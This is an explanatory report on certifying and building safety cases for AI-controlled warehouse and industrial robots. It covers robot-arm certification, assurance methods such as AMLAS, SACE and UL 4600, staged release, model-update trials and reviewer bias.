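Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) reports that the Finnish testing company SGS Fimko certified the MR-1, an industrial arm that works without a fence, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm has 47 safety functions, all rated PL d, and adjusts its speed when its sensors detect something moving nearby.

Those functions matter a lot because the arm can carry 5 kilograms and move at up to 10 metres per second. At both limits, the load alone would have 250 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 5 × 10²), compared with about 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Nearly all the protection therefore depends on the arm slowing down in time. Certification to PL d is useful evidence of how reliably the control system slows it.

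The certificate does not cover anything a customer later attaches to the arm or builds around it. A new shelf, for example, might hide a person from the sensors. Mantis calls the robot "safe-out-of-the-box", but ISO 10218-2 still requires an assessment of the tool, load and layout.

The MR-1's certification also does not show that a certification body has accepted a learned model as a safety function. Mantis advertises "Physical AI" but does not specify in its announcement whether any of the 47 certified functions use machine learning. A conventional sensor or a neural network could slow the arm, but certifying them would require very different evidence.

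| | Certified component | Certified robot | Assessed application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A safety processor | The MR-1 arm | The warehouse robot in its aisles |
| Main question | Can engineers use this part in a safety function of a given level? | Do the robot and its built-in safety functions meet the standard? | Are people safe with this tool, load, layout and task? |
| Usually responsible | Component manufacturer | Robot manufacturer | Integrator |
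| What remains open | Wiring, settings and the rest of the safety function | Tools, loads, surroundings and added software | Conditions and changes outside the assessment |

Before relying on a certificate, an integrator should check the edition of the standard, the exact hardware and software versions, the functions and levels covered, and the conditions of use. For example, a certificate for a scanner on a dry indoor floor gives little assurance if the robot also crosses a wet loading bay.

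Even if the warehouse robot's integrator holds valid certificates for the safety processor, the scanner and both arms, the robot could still stack drain cleaner on tissue boxes. The assessment of the application should cover that hazard, and the certificates for the parts are not evidence that anyone has considered it.

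## The safety case, staged release and model updates

The integrator must decide whether the warehouse robot as a whole is safe enough to work among pickers, and explains the decision in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and rebuttals

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the base stops within 0.75 metres from a speed of 1.2 metres per second". The evidence might be measurements from 300 braking tests. The argument explains why those tests support the claim, for instance because the floor, load and tyres matched the ones in the warehouse. A rebuttal is a reason for doubt, for example that the testers had fitted new tyres.

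Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain their method, Assurance 2.0, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. The method gives an unusually large role to rebuttals, called defeaters, which can target any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. Before the case is finished, engineers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They keep the refuted ones on file, so a later reviewer can see that someone has already considered the same doubt.

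Assurance 2.0 also separates what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. "The base stopped within 0.75 metres in 300 tests" is a measured claim. Engineers need a separate justification to move from it to the useful claim, "The base will stop within 0.75 metres in normal work." When they divide a claim into subclaims, the subclaims together must guarantee the larger claim.

### Which method covers which part of the robot

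| Method | What it addresses | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One machine-learning component, such as a network that detects pickers | The rest of the robot and the choice of acceptable risk |
| SACE | The whole robot, inside and outside its intended operating conditions | Learned components, work after release, cooperating fleets |
| UL 4600 | The whole product throughout its life | Detailed prompts for anything other than road vehicles |
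| Assurance 2.0 | The quality of the reasoning in any of these cases | The list of hazards for a particular robot |

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Much of the difficulty is in turning a safety requirement into something an engineer can test on a model. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of evidence that AMLAS calls for.

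An integrator that buys its model cannot produce all 34 AMLAS artefacts, because it did not choose the data or run the training. The supplier would have to complete those stages. AMLAS also concentrates on models that learn in advance from labelled examples, so it suits a picker detector better than a general planner.

The same university publishes a method for complete systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into two parts. The robot must be safe within its defined operating context, and it must remain safe if it leaves that context. The warehouse robot might leave it by rolling through an open door onto a wet loading bay. The engineers must show that the robot recognises the boundary, handles the transition and can keep risk low outside the context.

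UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), companies assess their own compliance, and an independent assessor also checks it. The standard contains long lists of prompts for things a safety case should consider. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), drew its prompts from cars and did not specifically try to cover other applications. The third edition added trucks. The prompts would help more with the robot's wheeled base than with its arms. Even for vehicles, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

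An integrator could reasonably use SACE for the overall structure, AMLAS for any learned safety component, and UL 4600 as a checklist for the years after release. Assurance 2.0 would then help reviewers challenge the resulting safety case.

### A short case for the warehouse robot

The safety case's top claim might be that in aisles 1 to 12, on dry floors and among trained staff, the risk of the robots injuring someone is acceptable.

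The word "acceptable" needs a number, such as at most one dangerous failure per million robot-hours. At that rate, 200 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every two and a half years. Engineers cannot decide alone whether that is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerability as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In the warehouse, the pickers bear most of the risk and the operator gets most of the benefit, so the pickers' representatives should have a say in setting the number.

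Six subclaims support the top claim:

| Part | Subclaim | Main evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI core | It proposes a dangerous action at most once in 100 hours | 300 hours of logged proposals, none dangerous | The result applies to one model version |
| Safety layer | No command reaches the motors without passing its checks | Tests with random and hostile commands; inspection of the relay | A technician could bypass the relay |
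| Stopping | From 1.2 m/s, the base stops within 0.75 metres and the grippers keep hold of the box | Tests with the heaviest load and worn tyres | A spill could make the floor slippery |
| People detection | The robot detects people early enough to stop before reaching them | Tests with standing and kneeling dummies in every aisle | A pallet could hide someone |
| Operation | Only trained staff enter, and the robot never receives drain cleaner | Door records; trial orders for drain cleaner | The inventory could be wrong |
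| Maintenance | Brakes, scanner and settings stay as tested | Weekly brake tests; daily comparison of settings | Someone could change a setting between checks |

If the stopping claim mentioned only the base, all six subclaims could be true and a box could still slide out of the grippers and hit a picker. The safety case therefore also needs a claim that the subclaims cover every hazard in the hazard analysis, and another that the analysis is complete.

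Completeness is usually the weakest part of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in working out what safety required, rather than in checking that the software met its requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

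### Answering the hidden-picker rebuttal

The most serious doubt in the table is about pallets, because a picker could step out from behind one when the robot is already too close to stop.

A slower speed can answer it in some places. If the robot passes blind spots at 0.3 metres per second, the separation formula gives a distance of 1.0 metre. The person covers 0.70 metres while the robot reacts and brakes, the robot covers 0.10, and the margin is 0.20. The integrator would need three kinds of evidence:

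- a survey showing that nobody can step into view less than 1.0 metre from the robot
- tests showing that the robot slows down for pallets that are missing from its map
- trials in which a dummy on a rail comes out from behind a pallet at walking speed

The survey may fail in a narrow aisle. If someone can appear within 0.6 metres, no robot speed is low enough, because the person covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act and the margin takes up the rest. The integrator could ban pallets from that aisle, add a safety-rated sensor with a view from the other side, or remove the aisle from the top claim.

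Even in wide aisles, someone might run out faster than the assumed 1.6 metres per second. The integrator should record this as a residual risk, with the name of the person who accepted it.

### Releasing the robot in stages

The thresholds below are illustrative, and each integrator has to derive its own from the risk assessment.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Stop criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced work | Evidence supports the safety-layer and stopping claims | The robot exceeds a limit, or a command skips the safety layer |
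| Supervised shared space, at reduced speed | 1,000 fenced hours without a stop event; hidden-picker rebuttal answered; volunteers trained | Any contact with a person, any breach of the separation distance, or an unexplained protective stop |
| Normal operation | 2,000 supervised hours without a stop event; needless stops at a level staff can handle; independent review complete | Any of the above, an unapproved software version, or a missed brake test |

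These hours are far too few to demonstrate a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours. They are meant to expose surprises while the fence or the low speed still limits the damage. The stop criteria include breaches of the separation distance because these are more common than injuries and give earlier warning. After a stop event, the robots should return to the previous stage until someone has found the cause.

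Anyone in the warehouse should be able to stop a single robot. One named person, such as the site's safety manager, should have authority to halt the whole fleet at every stage. That person should not report to the manager responsible for output, and a deputy should cover the night shift. Stanford Law School warns that a nominal supervisor offers little protection if intervening is practically impossible. The person in charge of halting the fleet therefore needs a working control and must be able to use it without asking permission. The control must also bring the robots to a safe state, since 200 robots that freeze at once could block the fire exits.

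### How Agility widened access to Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a similar progression for the company's humanoid, Digit. At first, the third-generation robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if it lost communication with the controller. Later versions had an onboard safety controller and could make a category 1 stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled stop before power is removed. Customers' staff also received a control pendant.

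Agility decided that even this was not enough to protect people nearby, so every deployed Digit has worked behind barriers. Its range of tasks there has grown. An independent laboratory recognised by OSHA inspected and approved Digit at a customer's site. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, the approval allowed the company to add a task, recycling plastic bins.

The next step is to let robots work near people without barriers, which Agility unveiled Digit 5 to do in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company operates at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 hours. Those hours are good evidence about falls and dropped bins, but weak evidence about working safely near people, because earlier models worked behind barriers and Digit 5 has new sensors for detecting people.

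Agility has not yet offered the shared-space stage to customers. It plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability at the end of that year, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Agility intends to move on to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. In a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, its co-founder Damion Shelton said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). *Built for the Real World* explains the safeguards well but gives no failure counts or criteria for removing the barriers, so outsiders cannot yet judge that argument.

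Other companies also make expansion depend on trials. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO may deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed. Companies should define success before such a trial starts, because they will be under strong pressure to call an ambiguous result a success once a rollout of that size depends on it.

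### Updating the model

Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the warehouse robot's planner. Stanford Law School recommends regression testing (repeating earlier tests to catch anything the change has broken), renewed validation and a documented decision. The safety case helps the integrator decide which tests to repeat.

| Subclaim | Effect of the new planner | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
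| AI core | Direct, since its mistakes may differ | Judgement tests and 300 hours of logged proposals |
| Safety layer | The checks are the same, but the commands may not be | Fault injection, including blocked actions |
| Stopping | Possible, if the planner carries boxes higher | Stops in any new arm position |
| People detection | None, if the scanner works independently | A check that its settings are unchanged |
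| Operation | Possible, since new routes may surprise pickers | Supervised trial |
| Maintenance | The list of approved versions changes | The daily comparison, with the new version entered |

The new planner can first run without controlling anything. It receives the same inputs as the old one, and engineers log what it would have done. This can expose bad decisions with little effort, but it has the same limits as replaying recorded data.

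Next, five of the 200 robots use the new planner, at reduced speed and under supervision. Each runs for 60 hours over eight shifts, giving 300 hours in total. The other 195 provide a comparison under the same conditions. If robots with the old planner drop two boxes per 100 hours, the five should drop about six if the new planner is no worse. If they drop 15, the safety manager should stop the trial even though nobody has been hurt, because chance alone would produce a result that bad in only about one in 700 trials.

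If the trial goes well, the update can go to 40 robots and then to the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby count the distribution of updates as a separate source of risk, and cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when the security company's faulty update disabled millions of computers. If an integrator updated all 200 robots overnight and the update was faulty, it would have no unaffected robots to fall back on.

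Before the trial, engineers should also store the old model, prompts, gate settings and interface software as one set and practise restoring it. A hosted planner can be restored only while the supplier keeps the old version running. A week of tests and eight working days of trials take about 17 days, which fits within the 32 days' notice that Google gave before shutting down one planner but not the 16 days it gave for another. Once the old version is shut down, the integrator can only fall back on a conventional program or park the robots.

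Monitoring continues after the last robot has the update. Agility plans to look for models that underperform, conditions nobody anticipated and gradual drift in behaviour. In the warehouse, a slow rise in late stops might come from the planner, worn brakes or a new kind of packaging, so engineers should compare robots by model version, age and aisle.

### New tasks and new places

Adding a task to a conventional robot takes programming, which gives someone a chance to ask about safety. With a general AI model, a shift manager may only have to type "sweep up the broken glass". The software has not changed, but nobody has assessed the robot for glass, a broom or a person kneeling to help. The safety case should therefore list the permitted tasks, and the decision gate should reject any other task until the integrator has approved it.

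A practical way to assess a change is to check each subclaim for evidence that the change makes out of date. A new box colour may require only some perception tests. Heavier boxes also affect stopping, and work during public visits undermines the claim that only trained staff enter.

Moving the robot to another site requires a reassessment even if its task stays the same. Agility acknowledges that field inspections like Digit's are site-specific. A second warehouse may have smoother floors, narrower aisles or a staff entrance at the end of aisle 3. The integrator can reuse the evidence about the relay and the gripper but has to repeat the blind-spot survey and the braking tests.

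### The risk of confirmation bias

A safety case starts from the conclusion its authors want to reach, and they may collect only evidence that supports it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias, poor handling of uncertainty and dependence on regulatory culture among the published criticisms. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of assurance.

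Part of their answer is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the robot fails dangerously once in a million hours or once in 10,000. The robot would complete an 800-hour trial without a dangerous failure 99.9% of the time at the lower rate and 92% of the time at the higher one, so this result should raise the reviewer's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only 52%. The dummy trials are much more informative, because a robot that hit the dummy in 10% of runs would pass 100 in a row only about three times in 100,000.

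Independent reviewers, who should have no stake in the release date, can also write a counter-case arguing that the robot is unsafe. For the warehouse, they might start from the near miss in aisle 7 and look for every other setting that could be lost in an update. NVIDIA says its own inspection laboratory will assess Digit's safety software and AI components before final third-party certification. Because NVIDIA sells some of the parts, the third-party certification is the stronger check on bias.

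Full independence is hard to achieve, because the integrator usually pays the reviewers, who may have the same training and assumptions as its engineers. Assurance 2.0 sets a high bar by asking for conclusions that no conceivable new information would change, but people can test a conclusion only against information they think of. Where no regulator reads the case before release, critical review also depends on the integrator's willingness to seek it.

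### Tasks that no fixed argument covers

A safety case covers a particular use, but companies buy general AI models partly for uses they have not thought of yet. DARPA, the US military's research agency, considers current assurance methods inadequate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language and work in unconstrained surroundings. It set up a research programme on the problem, with proposals due in January 2025.

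*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to address instructions. It splits the problem into two claims, that a vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. Because of the second claim, a developer can't make the case with a vehicle that refuses everything. The paper examines each claim in nine driving situations, including reversing, overtaking and changing lanes. A safety case for a warehouse robot could examine the same two claims for lifting, carrying and placing.

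The list of situations is finite, but each one allows an unlimited number of instructions, so the tests can only sample the combinations. An order to reverse, for example, may be safe or deadly depending on what is behind the vehicle. The example case also concerns a driving system in a simulator, so it doesn't show how well the approach works on a physical vehicle.

A narrower operating domain makes the safety case manageable. Limiting a robot to twelve aisles, sealed boxes and a short list of tasks leaves far fewer situations to examine than asking it to "help in the warehouse". Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further and using very small domains, which they call micro-ODDs, so that the system relies less on AI perception. With simple guards around the AI as well, the safety claim can still hold when the robot receives a strange instruction, as long as the resulting movement stays within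 the limits.

Some hazards remain despite both measures. The robot may not recognise when it has left its domain, for example because a leaking box looks much like the sealed ones around it. Guards on speed and distance do not prevent it from putting a bottle in an unsafe place. Narrowing the domain also reduces the robot's commercial value, because a robot confined to twelve aisles and three tasks may do little that a cheaper, conventionally programmed machine could not. The integrator will be under constant pressure to add aisles or tasks, and each addition needs new evidence before the top claim can include it.
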